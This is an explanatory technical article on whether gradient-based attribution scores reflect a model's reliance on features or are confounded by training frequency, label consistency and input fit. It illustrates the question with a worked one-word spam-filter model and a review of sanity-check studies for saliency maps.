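# Do gradient-based attribution scores measure reliance, or training frequency, label consistency and input fit?

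## What gradient-based attribution computes and what reliance means

Gradient-based attribution methods score how much something mattered to a machine-learning model's output. They can score input features (such as pixels or words), components inside the model (such as neurons) or training examples. They all use derivatives of either the model's output or its loss, the number that measures how wrong the model is on an example and that training reduces. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats attribution to features, components and training examples as three versions of one problem and lists gradient methods for each.

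A high attribution score may mean that the model relies on what was scored, which is how people commonly read it. The score might also be high because a pattern appeared often in training, because the pattern nearly always came with the same label, or because of how well this particular input fits its label. To tell these explanations apart, we need exact definitions of the score and of reliance. They are different kinds of quantity, since the score is computed from gradients and reliance is found by changing something and measuring the effect.

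### From a slope to a score

Suppose a spam filter takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, each the count of one word in an email, and outputs a logit $f(x)$, the raw score for "spam" before the filter turns it into a probability. The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the logit changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and every other count stays the same. If the derivative for the word "prize" is 2, raising that count by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02. Real word counts are whole numbers, but the filter's formula also accepts fractions. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives, and software computes it in one backward pass through the model.

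The simplest score is the input gradient itself:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Some users keep the sign and others take the absolute value, but either way the score describes only very small changes. Suppose "prize" adds the smaller of its count and 1 to the logit, so only the first occurrence matters. In an email with two occurrences, the slope is zero, yet deleting both lowers the logit by 1. This flatness is known as saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, gives it as the reason a feature can matter a good deal and still get a gradient near zero.

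Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the amount of the feature present:

$$\phi_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This estimates how much the output would fall if the feature went to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. That assumption holds for a linear model, so the estimate is exact. In the two-"prize" email, the estimate is still zero.

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the slope along a path. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of everything (an empty email, say), and the method adds up derivatives on the straight line from there to the real input:

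$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the email with two occurrences, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which matches the effect of deletion. The scores of all features sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule, because the slopes along the path, each multiplied by how far its feature moves, add up to the total change in $f$.

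Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. From the baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature ½. From the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, although the model and its prediction are unchanged. Setting either feature to zero while leaving the other at 1 takes the output from 1 to 0, so by that test each feature has an effect of 1. Gradient times input also gives each feature 1 here, but its scores sum to 2, twice the output they are supposed to divide.

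The formulas have more in common than the disagreement suggests. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) proved that any method satisfying completeness and two other standard axioms equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also satisfies a smoothness condition, the model's curvature limits the remainder, which is zero when the model is linear. So if some factor distorts the gradient of a nearly linear model, switching to a more elaborate method of this kind does little to remove the distortion.

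### Components and training examples

Researchers who study the insides of models want to know which parts produce a given behaviour. The direct way to find out is ablation: force a component's activation $o$ to zero, or to its average value, run the model again and record the change in some output $F$. This takes a separate run for every component, and a large model has a great many. Gradients provide a shortcut, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, derive from a first-order Taylor expansion. If the component changes by $\Delta o$, then

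$$F(o + \Delta o) - F(o) \approx \nabla_o F^{\top} \Delta o$$

and removing it altogether means $\Delta o = -o$, so that

$$F(0) - F(o) \approx -\nabla_o F^{\top} o$$

Apart from the sign, this is gradient times input with a component in place of a word. It has the same weakness, because the expansion is accurate for small changes and removing a component is often a large change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe gradients as a local proxy that does not establish causal necessity, and they advise running real interventions after a gradient ranking.

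For a training example the derivative runs over the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. Write $L(z)$ for the loss on an example $z$. The basic score is a dot product between two gradients:

$$\psi(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) = \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{train}}) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})$$

Multiplying the two gradients estimates how a single training step changes the test loss. A step of size $\eta$ on the training example moves the parameters by $-\eta \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{train}})$, which changes the test loss by $-\eta\,\psi$ to first order. A positive score therefore means that learning from the training email lowers the loss on the test email. Of the variants that Zhang, Han and colleagues describe, GradCos divides out the lengths of both gradients and keeps only their directions, and TracIn adds up the dot products over training. Influence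 functions also account for the curvature of the loss. The lengths matter because an example that the model fits badly tends to have a long gradient.

### Reliance as the result of an intervention

A model relies on a feature or component to the extent that its output changes when somebody removes or alters that feature or component. For input features Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned a closely related idea into a formal measure, which they named model reliance. Take a trained model $f$ and a variable $X_1$, with $X_2$ standing for all the other variables and $Y$ for the label. The ordinary expected loss is

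$$e_{\text{orig}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\, L\big(f, (Y, X_1, X_2)\big)$$

Now draw two independent cases, $a$ and $b$. Keep the label and the other variables of case $b$, but take $X_1$ from case $a$:

$$e_{\text{switch}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\, L\big(f, (Y^{(b)}, X_1^{(a)}, X_2^{(b)})\big)$$

The swapped variable keeps its usual range of values and loses every connection to the case in hand. Model reliance is the ratio

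$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

A value of 1 means that scrambling the variable leaves the model's loss unchanged, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubles. If a spam filter has an average loss of 0.10, and giving each email the "prize" count of some other email raises the loss to 0.15, the filter's reliance on "prize" is 1.5. Values below 1 can occur, for example when a model treats a variable as a sign of spam but it actually indicates legitimate email. Fisher and colleagues also allow the difference $e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}}$ instead of the ratio.

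Model reliance is an average over many cases, while an input gradient describes one. Model reliance also measures errors, so a variable can change a model's outputs without affecting the average loss, and it is better to measure outputs directly if they are what matters. Shuffling also creates combinations that may never occur in real data. If two words always appear together, an email with only one of them is unlike anything the model has seen, and the model's behaviour on it may be a poor guide to its behaviour on other emails.

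Dropping the variable and retraining measures a different quantity, which Fisher and colleagues call algorithm reliance because the original and retrained models share a fitting procedure. They point out that the result depends on both models, and that the retrained one may use a substitute for the missing variable. A filter that relies heavily on "prize" could perform just as well after retraining without the word if "winner" is equally useful.

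There are fewer ways to intervene on a training example, because an email that has already shaped the parameters can't simply be deleted from the finished model. The standard intervention is leave-one-out retraining, which compares a model trained with the example to one trained without it. Zhang, Han and colleagues note that this overlooks interactions between data points. For example, if the training set contains a hundred copies of one spam email, removing one copy changes almost nothing, even if the filter depends heavily on the pattern they share. Repetition can therefore lower reliance on each example while raising reliance on the pattern.

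### Frequency, consistency and input fit

Suppose the filter learned from 1,000 emails, 400 spam and 600 genuine, and "prize" occurs in 50 of them. The frequency of the pattern is the share of training examples that contain it, here 5%. Its consistency is the share of its occurrences that carry the same label, which is 90% if 45 of those 50 emails are spam. The two can vary separately. If "prize" occurred in 200 emails and 180 of them were spam, its consistency would be the same but its frequency would be four times as high. Consistency has to be compared with the overall mix of labels, because a word scattered at random through these emails would still go with "genuine" about 60% of the time.

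Input fit concerns an individual email and its label, and there are two ways to measure it. The label residual is 1 minus the probability that the filter gives to the label. If the filter gives "spam" a probability of 0.7 for an email labeled spam, the residual is 0.3. Class typicality, $p(x \mid y)$, is how probable the email is among emails of its class. It is a property of the data, so it can be defined without a filter.

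These measures of fit often agree, but they can differ. A two-word email reading "see attached" may be typical of spam but equally common in genuine mail, so the filter can do no better than even odds, which leaves a residual of 0.5. A long, courteous letter from an imaginary solicitor is unusual for spam, but if it mentions a prize, the filter may give "spam" a probability of 0.98, which leaves a residual of only 0.02. An experiment that varies one kind of fit therefore may not vary the other.

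### When a factor is a confound

Frequent patterns might well get higher attribution scores than rare ones, but this wouldn't show that the scores measure frequency rather than reliance, because frequency is one reason models come to rely on a pattern. Consider a spam filter that adds up weighted word counts. During training, the weight on "prize" changes only when an email contains the word, so in a training run of limited length a more frequent word gets more updates. Label consistency determines whether those updates go in the same direction. Emails that pair "prize" with spam raise the weight, and emails that pair it with genuine mail lower it. More frequency and more consistency can each produce a larger weight, and a larger weight is greater reliance by any definition, so a perfectly accurate measure of reliance would correlate with both.

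Here, a confound is a factor that changes the attribution score while reliance stays the same. For example, suppose "prize" appears in 5% of one filter's training emails and 20% of another's. In the first filter, deleting the word from a test email lowers the logit by 1.0, and the attribution score is also 1.0. In the second, the score is 1.6. If deleting the word lowers the second filter's logit by 1.6, the higher frequency has increased reliance and the score has tracked it correctly. If deletion still lowers the logit by 1.0, frequency has inflated the score. A study that records only frequencies and scores can't distinguish these outcomes, however many words it includes.

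Input fit is easier to study in one respect, because it varies from email to email within a single trained filter and an experimenter can compare inputs without retraining. The experimenter still has to measure reliance for each email, since a filter may depend on "prize" in one email and hardly at all in another, where a dozen other words support the same classification.

In principle, a feature's attribution score can fail to reflect how a model responds when that feature changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. For reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, two models can share an attribution but respond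 in entirely different ways when a feature changes near the input. The converse also holds, and is closer to the definition of a confound. For any two different attribution values, there are pairs of models that have those values and behave identically near the input.

This is a worst-case result. It shows that suitable pairs of models exist, but not whether ordinary training produces them or whether frequency, consistency or fit would separate them. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient for infinitesimally small changes, which the gradient describes correctly by definition. Much of the problem comes from the baseline. Two filters may agree on every email resembling the one under study but disagree about the empty email used as the baseline, and integrated gradients will then give them different scores. Small edits to the email would show equal reliance, but blanking it would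 show a difference. So the claim that a score changed while reliance did not is incomplete until the experimenter names the intervention used to measure reliance. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the change of interest and then querying the model repeatedly under that change.

### Features that a model uses although they carry no information

Reliance also differs from informativeness, the statistical connection between a feature and the label. In statistics, a suppressor is a variable that has no such connection but still improves predictions because it cancels noise in another variable.

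Suppose half of all emails are spam, that each spam email contains one link from its sender, and that genuine emails contain none. The office mail system adds a footer with one link to half of all messages, at random. The filter sees $x_1$, the total number of links, and $x_2$, the number of footer links. With $y = 1$ for spam and $y = 0$ for genuine mail,

$$x_1 = y + x_2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = x_1 - x_2$$

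On its own, $x_2$ doesn't help identify spam, since half the emails with a footer link are spam and so are half of those without one. But the filter $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ classifies every email correctly. A filter that uses only $x_1$ can do no better than chance on emails with exactly one link. These make up half of all emails, so it gets a quarter of all emails wrong.

The input gradient of the perfect filter is $(1, -1)$, so the footer count gets a score as large as that of the total. An intervention confirms that the filter relies on it. Shuffling $x_2$ between emails raises the expected squared error from 0 to 0.5, and shuffling $x_1$ raises it to 1. (The original loss is zero, so this is a case for the difference version of model reliance.)

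*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyzes a two-variable problem of the same type and finds that several popular XAI (explainable AI) methods give the suppressor a non-zero score when the features are correlated. According to *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), the best possible model for the same problem has to put weight on the suppressor. Better training would therefore not remove the score. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppression in causal terms, using a collider, which is a variable with two separate causes. The total number of links is a collider because it depends on both the sender and the footer. These two causes are unrelated across all emails but become related among emails with the same total. Among emails with exactly one link, for example, a footer link proves that the email is genuine.

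Whether the score on a suppressor is a mistake depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one with a statistical dependence on the label, and many popular methods do badly by that standard. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes a similar criticism of permutation importance, the shuffling test from which Fisher and colleagues developed model reliance. It warns that high importance on a protected attribute such as race need not mean that a model "uses" it for prediction, since the model may only be removing variance related to it from other variables. The warning is fair if "uses" means "treats as evidence about the label". Under the interventional definition, however, the model does use the attribute, because changing it changes the output, and a gradient that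 reflects this is correct. Benchmarks that penalize every score on an uninformative feature therefore test for informativeness, and a method can fail them while measuring reliance correctly.

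## A one-feature model in which each factor can be calculated

A logistic model with a single feature can be solved by hand, so we can change training frequency, label consistency and input fit one at a time and compute both the attribution score and the model's reliance on the feature. The model illustrates how the factors work but is not evidence about large networks.

Reduce the spam filter to one word. Let $x = 1$ if an email contains "prize" and $x = 0$ otherwise, and let $y = 1$ for spam and $y = 0$ for genuine mail. The logit is $z = wx$, where $w$ is the weight on the word, and the probability of spam is

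$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The filter adds no constant to the logit, so an email without "prize" gets a logit of 0 and a probability of ½. Deleting "prize" lowers the logit by $w$, to 0. The derivative of the logit with respect to $x$ is also $w$, so for this filter the input gradient of the logit equals reliance.

### Frequency matters through the penalty on weights

Let $f$ now stand for the word's frequency and $q$ for its consistency with the label spam. Training minimizes the average cross-entropy loss, which for each email is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Many training procedures also add a penalty on large weights, such as $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$. This is a form of regularization. Emails without the word have a loss of $\ln 2$ whatever $w$ is, so the quantity to minimize is

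$$J(w) = -f\big[q \ln \sigma(w) + (1-q)\ln(1-\sigma(w))\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2 + \text{constant}$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$f\,(q - \sigma(w)) = \lambda w$$

Without a penalty the right-hand side is zero, so $\sigma(w) = q$ and the frequency drops out. With a penalty it stays in. For a word with a consistency of 0.9, the weights are:

| Frequency $f$ | Weight without penalty | Weight with $\lambda = 0.01$ |
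|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln 9 ≈ 2.197 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 2.197 | 1.24 |
| 0.01 | 2.197 | 0.32 |

Dividing the condition by $f$ gives an effective penalty of $\lambda/f$, which is a hundred times as large for a word in 1% of emails as for a word in all of them. In the right-hand column, frequency changes the model's actual reliance on the word, and the logit gradient correctly changes with it.

Goodman's *Exponential Priors for Maximum Entropy Models* states the condition in terms of counts, for logistic models in general. Without a penalty, the expected count of a feature with a label under the trained model equals its actual count in the training data. A Gaussian prior, the probabilistic form of the squared penalty, lowers the expected count by the weight divided by the prior's variance. The weight therefore depends on how many times a feature occurs as well as on the share of examples that contain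 it. If the variance stays fixed while the training set grows tenfold, a word in 10% of the emails gets a weight of 1.99 instead of 1.24.

Other penalties treat rare words differently. An exponential prior, which Goodman recommends for some tasks, subtracts a constant from the count and sets the weight to zero if too little remains. If the constant is 1% of the number of training emails, the three weights become 2.09, 1.39 and 0. The rarest word then has no effect on the filter's output, although it is as consistent as the others.

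With dropout, by contrast, the best weight in the one-word filter does not depend on the word's frequency. Dropout sets features to zero at random during training and scales up the rest. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that it acts approximately as a penalty that a feature incurs only in the examples where it occurs. In the one-word filter, $f$ therefore multiplies both the loss and the penalty, so it cancels. If training drops half the occurrences and doubles the rest, the best weight satisfies $\sigma(2w) = 0.9$, so $w = 1.10$ at every frequency.

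Wager and colleagues tested the difference in a simulation with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. On test examples with at least one useful feature active, logistic regression reached an accuracy of 0.66 with the squared penalty and 0.73 with dropout. They measured accuracy, so the result only suggests that the dropout models relied more on the rare features. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) supports that interpretation with bounds suggesting that the exact dropout penalty is weaker for rare features than for frequent ones. Changing the regularizer but not the attribution method might therefore remove a correlation between frequency and gradient scores, whether for words in emails or tokens in a language model.

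The answer also depends on the intervention. Suppose the weight is 2.197 at every frequency $f$ and half of the emails without "prize" are spam. Shuffling the word between emails, as Fisher and colleagues do to measure model reliance, then raises the expected loss by $0.4 \ln 9 \times f(1-f)$. The increase is 0.079 at $f = 0.1$, 0.009 at $f = 0.01$, and zero at $f = 1$, where every email contains the word and shuffling changes nothing. So frequency affects reliance averaged over all emails, even when deleting the word has the same effect in every email that contains it.

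### Fit changes the gradients of the loss and the probability

So far the score has been the derivative of the logit. Software can just as easily differentiate the loss $L$ or the probability, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = (p - y)\,w \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,w$$

The size of $p - y$ is the label residual. The factor $p(1-p)$ measures saturation. It is largest at $p = 0.5$ and approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the corresponding formulas for any number of classes.

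The unpenalized filter has $w = 2.197$ and gives $p = 0.9$ for two identical emails that contain "prize", one labeled spam and the other genuine. The loss gradient is $-0.1 \times 2.197 = -0.22$ for the spam email and $0.9 \times 2.197 = 1.98$ for the genuine one. The scores differ ninefold in size, but the filter, the input and the effect of deleting "prize" on the logit are the same. The difference comes only from the residual ($-0.1$ or $0.9$), which is therefore a confound by the definition used here.

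A loss gradient should arguably be compared with reliance measured in loss. Deleting the word raises the loss on the spam email by 0.59, from 0.105 to 0.693, and lowers the loss on the genuine email by 1.61, from 2.303 to 0.693. These effects differ by a factor of 2.7, while the gradients differ by a factor of 9. The gradient understates the effect on the email that fits its label and overstates it on the email that doesn't.

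Showing saturation requires evidence besides "prize", so let the rest of each email add a fixed amount to the logit. The total logit, including the 2.197 from "prize", is 0 in one email and 4 in another. Deleting "prize" lowers both logits by 2.197.

| Total logit | $p$ | Logit gradient | Probability gradient | Fall in probability when "prize" is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.197 | 0.549 | 0.40 |
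| 4 | 0.98 | 2.197 | 0.039 | 0.12 |

The probability gradient is 14 times as large in the uncertain email. If probability is what matters, part of that gap reflects a real difference, since deleting "prize" has about three times the effect there. The rest comes from using the slope at one point to estimate a large change. Integrated gradients, applied to the probability with the same email minus "prize" as the baseline, would give 0.40 for the uncertain email and 0.12 for the other, because its scores sum to the actual change.

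The two factors also differ when the filter is badly wrong. If a spam email has a total logit of $-4$, the probability gradient is again 0.039, but the loss gradient is $-2.16$, almost as large in magnitude as the weight.

In a filter with many words, $p - y$ and $p(1-p)$ each multiply every word's weight by the same number, so neither changes the ranking of words within one email. They do affect comparisons between emails and averages over a data set. This fits some preliminary image tests by Lerma and Lucas, who replaced the probability with its logarithm and, with few exceptions, found no noticeable difference. The derivative of $\ln p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$, and $p$ is a single number for the whole image. In the example they show, the change did matter for a method that sums gradients over a sequence of inputs, along which $p$ varies.

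The label can also reverse the signs of the scores. Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, used the correct labels to compute integrated gradients for four language models. On a multiple-choice task about court rulings, the scores for an example generally summed to a negative number if the model had answered correctly and a positive number if it had not. This difference was clear for a general-purpose model and barely visible for one trained only on legal text. Belew's explanation is that the gradient reverses direction between examples the model answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly.

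### Consistency and the equal totals

Consider 100 training emails that contain "prize", of which 90 are spam. In the unpenalized filter each spam email has a residual of 0.1 and each genuine one a residual of 0.9. The derivative of an email's loss with respect to the weight is $(p-y)x$, so the totals are

$$90 \times 0.1 = 9 \qquad\qquad 10 \times 0.9 = 9$$

This balance is the optimum condition itself. With $n$ occurrences, the derivatives sum to zero when

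$$nq(1-p) = n(1-q)p$$

which holds only at $p = q$, where each side equals $nq(1-q)$. The minority must have larger individual gradients because there are fewer of them to balance the majority. An email with a wrong label usually belongs to this minority, which is why people search for labeling errors among examples with large gradients.

With a penalty, the majority and minority totals are no longer equal. If $\lambda = 0.01$ and 100 of 1,000 training emails contain "prize", $p$ falls to 0.776, the majority total becomes 20.2 and the minority total becomes 7.8. The gradient of the penalty offsets the difference.

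The residuals complicate averaging the sizes of loss gradients to find out which words matter. At the unpenalized optimum, the average size over emails containing the word is $2q(1-q)w$. As consistency rises, $w$ grows but $q(1-q)$ shrinks.

| Consistency $q$ | Weight $w$ | Probability gradient | Average size of loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
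| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The filter relies on the most consistent word eleven times as much as on the least consistent one, but the probability gradient and the average loss gradient both rank the most consistent word last.

Here consistency changes reliance as well as the score. We can hold reliance fixed by using the penalty to give two words with different consistency the same weight. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a word with a consistency of 0.9 that appears in 10% of emails gets a weight of 1.24, and so does a word with a consistency of about 0.79 that appears in every email. Their logit and probability gradients are identical, but their average loss gradients are 0.35 and 0.42. Consistency is therefore a confound for the loss gradient in the strict sense that it changes the score even when reliance is fixed.

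### For training examples, the residual can be part of the answer

When the score concerns a training email, the residual may reflect a real effect. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect of removing an example by multiplying its gradient by the inverse of the loss's curvature. For the one-word filter without a penalty, the estimated change in the weight is

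$$\Delta w \approx \frac{p - y}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

With 100 occurrences, the denominator is 9, so removing a spam email should change the weight by $-0.011$ and removing a genuine one should change it by $+0.100$. Retraining without the spam email gives a change of $\ln(89/10) - \ln 9 = -0.011$, and retraining without the genuine one gives $\ln(90/9) - \ln 9 = +0.105$. Removing an email from the genuine minority therefore has about nine times the effect of removing a spam email. Koh and Liang found something similar with logistic regression on handwritten 1s and 7s, where leaving the residual out of the formula overstated the influence of many training images.

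The formula also includes the number of occurrences, so with 1,000 occurrences instead of 100, each email has a tenth of the effect, although its gradient is the same. A plain dot product of gradients doesn't reflect this fall in reliance because it lacks the curvature term, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, nevertheless got better results by removing the residual from the gradients of training documents. They replaced cross-entropy with the negative log-odds, $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, using the identity

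$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. A language model makes a prediction at every token, so under cross-entropy the tokens it predicts confidently add almost nothing to a document's gradient, even if they state the fact under investigation. To check the change by intervention, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents from an existing fact-tracing benchmark and retrained. With an attribution method called TRAK, the largest removal lowered factual accuracy by 8% under the usual score and by 40% under the log-odds score.

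The results are compatible, since Koh and Liang's estimate concerns one example and this test removes many. In the one-word filter, the estimates for 80 of the 90 spam emails add up to a fall of 0.89 in the weight. Removing those 80 leaves ten emails of each kind, and the weight falls by 2.197, to zero. Because well-learned examples have small residuals, adding up their individual estimates can understate how much they matter together. That may be only part of the explanation, because Yu and colleagues also attribute the poor scores to irrelevant tokens that drown out the useful ones.

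### Choosing an output, and what one feature leaves out

In the one-word filter, training frequency, label consistency and input fit do not confound the logit gradient. The probability gradient varies with how strongly the other evidence already favors one label, and the loss gradient varies with the label residual and label consistency. Frequency affects these input gradients only by changing the weight.

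That favours the logit for measuring how a model uses a feature, but researchers disagree about which to use in practice. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, partly because adding the same amount to every class's logit doesn't change the predictions but may change the logit gradients. This problem can't arise in the one-word filter, which has a single logit. Lerma and Lucas make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight a network's internal image maps. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports nearly the opposite. Methods of the Grad-CAM family tended to do better with probabilities and integration-based methods with logits, while neither was consistently better for simple gradient methods.

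The filter is also linear in its only feature. If "prize" and "winner" were each enough to mark an email as spam, the effect of deleting one would depend on whether the other was present. The slope at one point could then miss the effect of deleting both.

The filter also can't memorize exceptions. It can't distinguish between emails containing "prize", so the residual of the ten genuine ones stays at 0.9 however long training continues. A model with many features can often use other features of those emails to fit every label, which is known as interpolation. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that this happens in a linear classifier with nearly as many features as examples, some of them mislabeled. Early in training, the residuals of correctly labeled examples shrink and those of mislabeled ones grow. Eventually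 the classifier fits all the labels, so the large gradients from the minority examples disappear.

Finally, the calculations assume that training reaches the optimum. If training instead starts from $w = 0$ without a penalty and stops after 1,000 steps of size 0.1, the weights at frequencies of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 are 2.20, 1.64 and 0.35, because a rare word's weight grows more slowly. This pattern is close to the one the squared penalty produced, so frequency can change reliance even without explicit regularization.

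## Shuffled labels and uninformative watermarks

In the one-word spam filter, a less consistent word got a smaller weight and therefore a smaller logit gradient. Experimenters can make the same kind of change with image classifiers by altering how reliably a visual pattern goes with a label. They then train a new network and compare the attribution maps, which color each pixel by its score. If the network's reliance on the pattern has changed but the maps have not, the scores reflect something other than reliance. In images, the main candidate is visual salience, which is how much a pattern stands out through brightness or contrast, regardless of what the network has learned.

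### Training on permuted labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a data randomization test. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, its counterpart for clothing. They trained one network on the true labels and another of the same design on randomly permuted labels. The second network reached more than 95% accuracy on its training images, which it could do only by memorizing them, but did no better than chance on new ones. Adebayo and colleagues then computed saliency maps from both networks for the same test images.

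Permuting the labels doesn't change the images, so every shape is as frequent as before, but its label consistency drops sharply. The shape of a 3 goes with the label "3" almost every time in the original data and about one time in ten after the permutation.

The experimenters compared maps using Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by score and measures how well the two rankings agree. They calculated it once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values. The plain gradient changed substantially, as did SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradient values on the way back through the network, still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, many scores changed sign but the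 digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. A later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), notes that for some methods the similarity measures distinguished between maps that looked nearly the same.

The digit stays visible because these two methods multiply by the input. Background pixels in MNIST images are zero, so their product with any gradient is zero. Take four pixels with values $(0, 0, 0.8, 1)$. If one network's gradient is $(2, -1, 1, -3)$ and another's is $(-1, 3, -2, 1)$, the scores are $(0, 0, 0.8, -3)$ and $(0, 0, -1.6, 1)$. The gradients have opposite signs at every pixel, but both maps are nonzero only at the two digit pixels. Gupta and Arora (2019) make the general point in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* that multiplying an image by two different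 random vectors gives two pictures that look much alike.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues checked this in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) by leaving out the multiplication. For a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels, integrated gradients showed the digit with the multiplier and looked random without it. For a language model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, however, the word scores looked quite different after label shuffling even with the multiplier. The model represents each word by a long list of numbers, and adding up the scores over that list lets positive and negative values cancel.

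### Criticisms of the test

The black background also distorts the correlations. Suppose a share $k$ of the pixels has a score of exactly zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and unrelated. Both maps then put the same pixels at the bottom of the ranking, and in a large image the rank correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{3k}{3k + (1-k)^2}$$

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) reports that roughly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. It replies to a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which compared trained networks with randomly weighted ones. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation for integrated gradients fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4, the level that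 two random gradients reach when multiplied by the same image. When they instead kept the signs, it fell to zero. A note on the workshop paper says that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* addresses these concerns, and that later paper reports correlations both with and without signs.

An MNIST digit is also the only object in its picture, so a map that shows the digit may be right for both networks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) made this argument about networks with random weights, and it applies at least as well to permuted labels. A network that has memorized thousands of arbitrary labels must distinguish one 3 from another by their strokes, so it may rely on those pixels as much as a network trained on the true labels does. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps but did not report how either network's output changed when they altered the pixels,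 so the persistence of the digit doesn't establish an error.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks that change which part of the image determines the label. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST images, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In the examples they show, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlight the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In another task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Maps from the network trained on this task concentrated on the espresso, while maps from networks without that training highlighted both halves. Here the scores did follow the object that consistently matched the label, although the evidence is a small set of maps judged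 by eye.

An attribution method can also do well on a randomization test without producing good maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that pure noise does extremely well on this kind of test, because two unrelated noise patterns have no covariance and therefore little measured similarity. The gradients of deep networks are noisy, which makes them appear sensitive to randomization. Binder and colleagues also measured reliance directly by replacing image patches with blurred copies and recording the change in the prediction. Guided backpropagation predicted these changes better than the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients, although it had done worse than all of them on the randomization test.

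In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the advantage of noisy methods by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the input. The maps of gradient methods before and after randomization then looked much more alike, and the largest gap between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. They also proposed a second test, which measures how much a map's complexity rises after full randomization instead of how similar the maps are. No method was consistently best on it. Both papers concern randomized weights. Their objection to the order in which experimenters randomize the layers does not apply to permuted labels, which require retraining the whole network from scratch. Their objection about noise still applies because the maps are compared in the same way.

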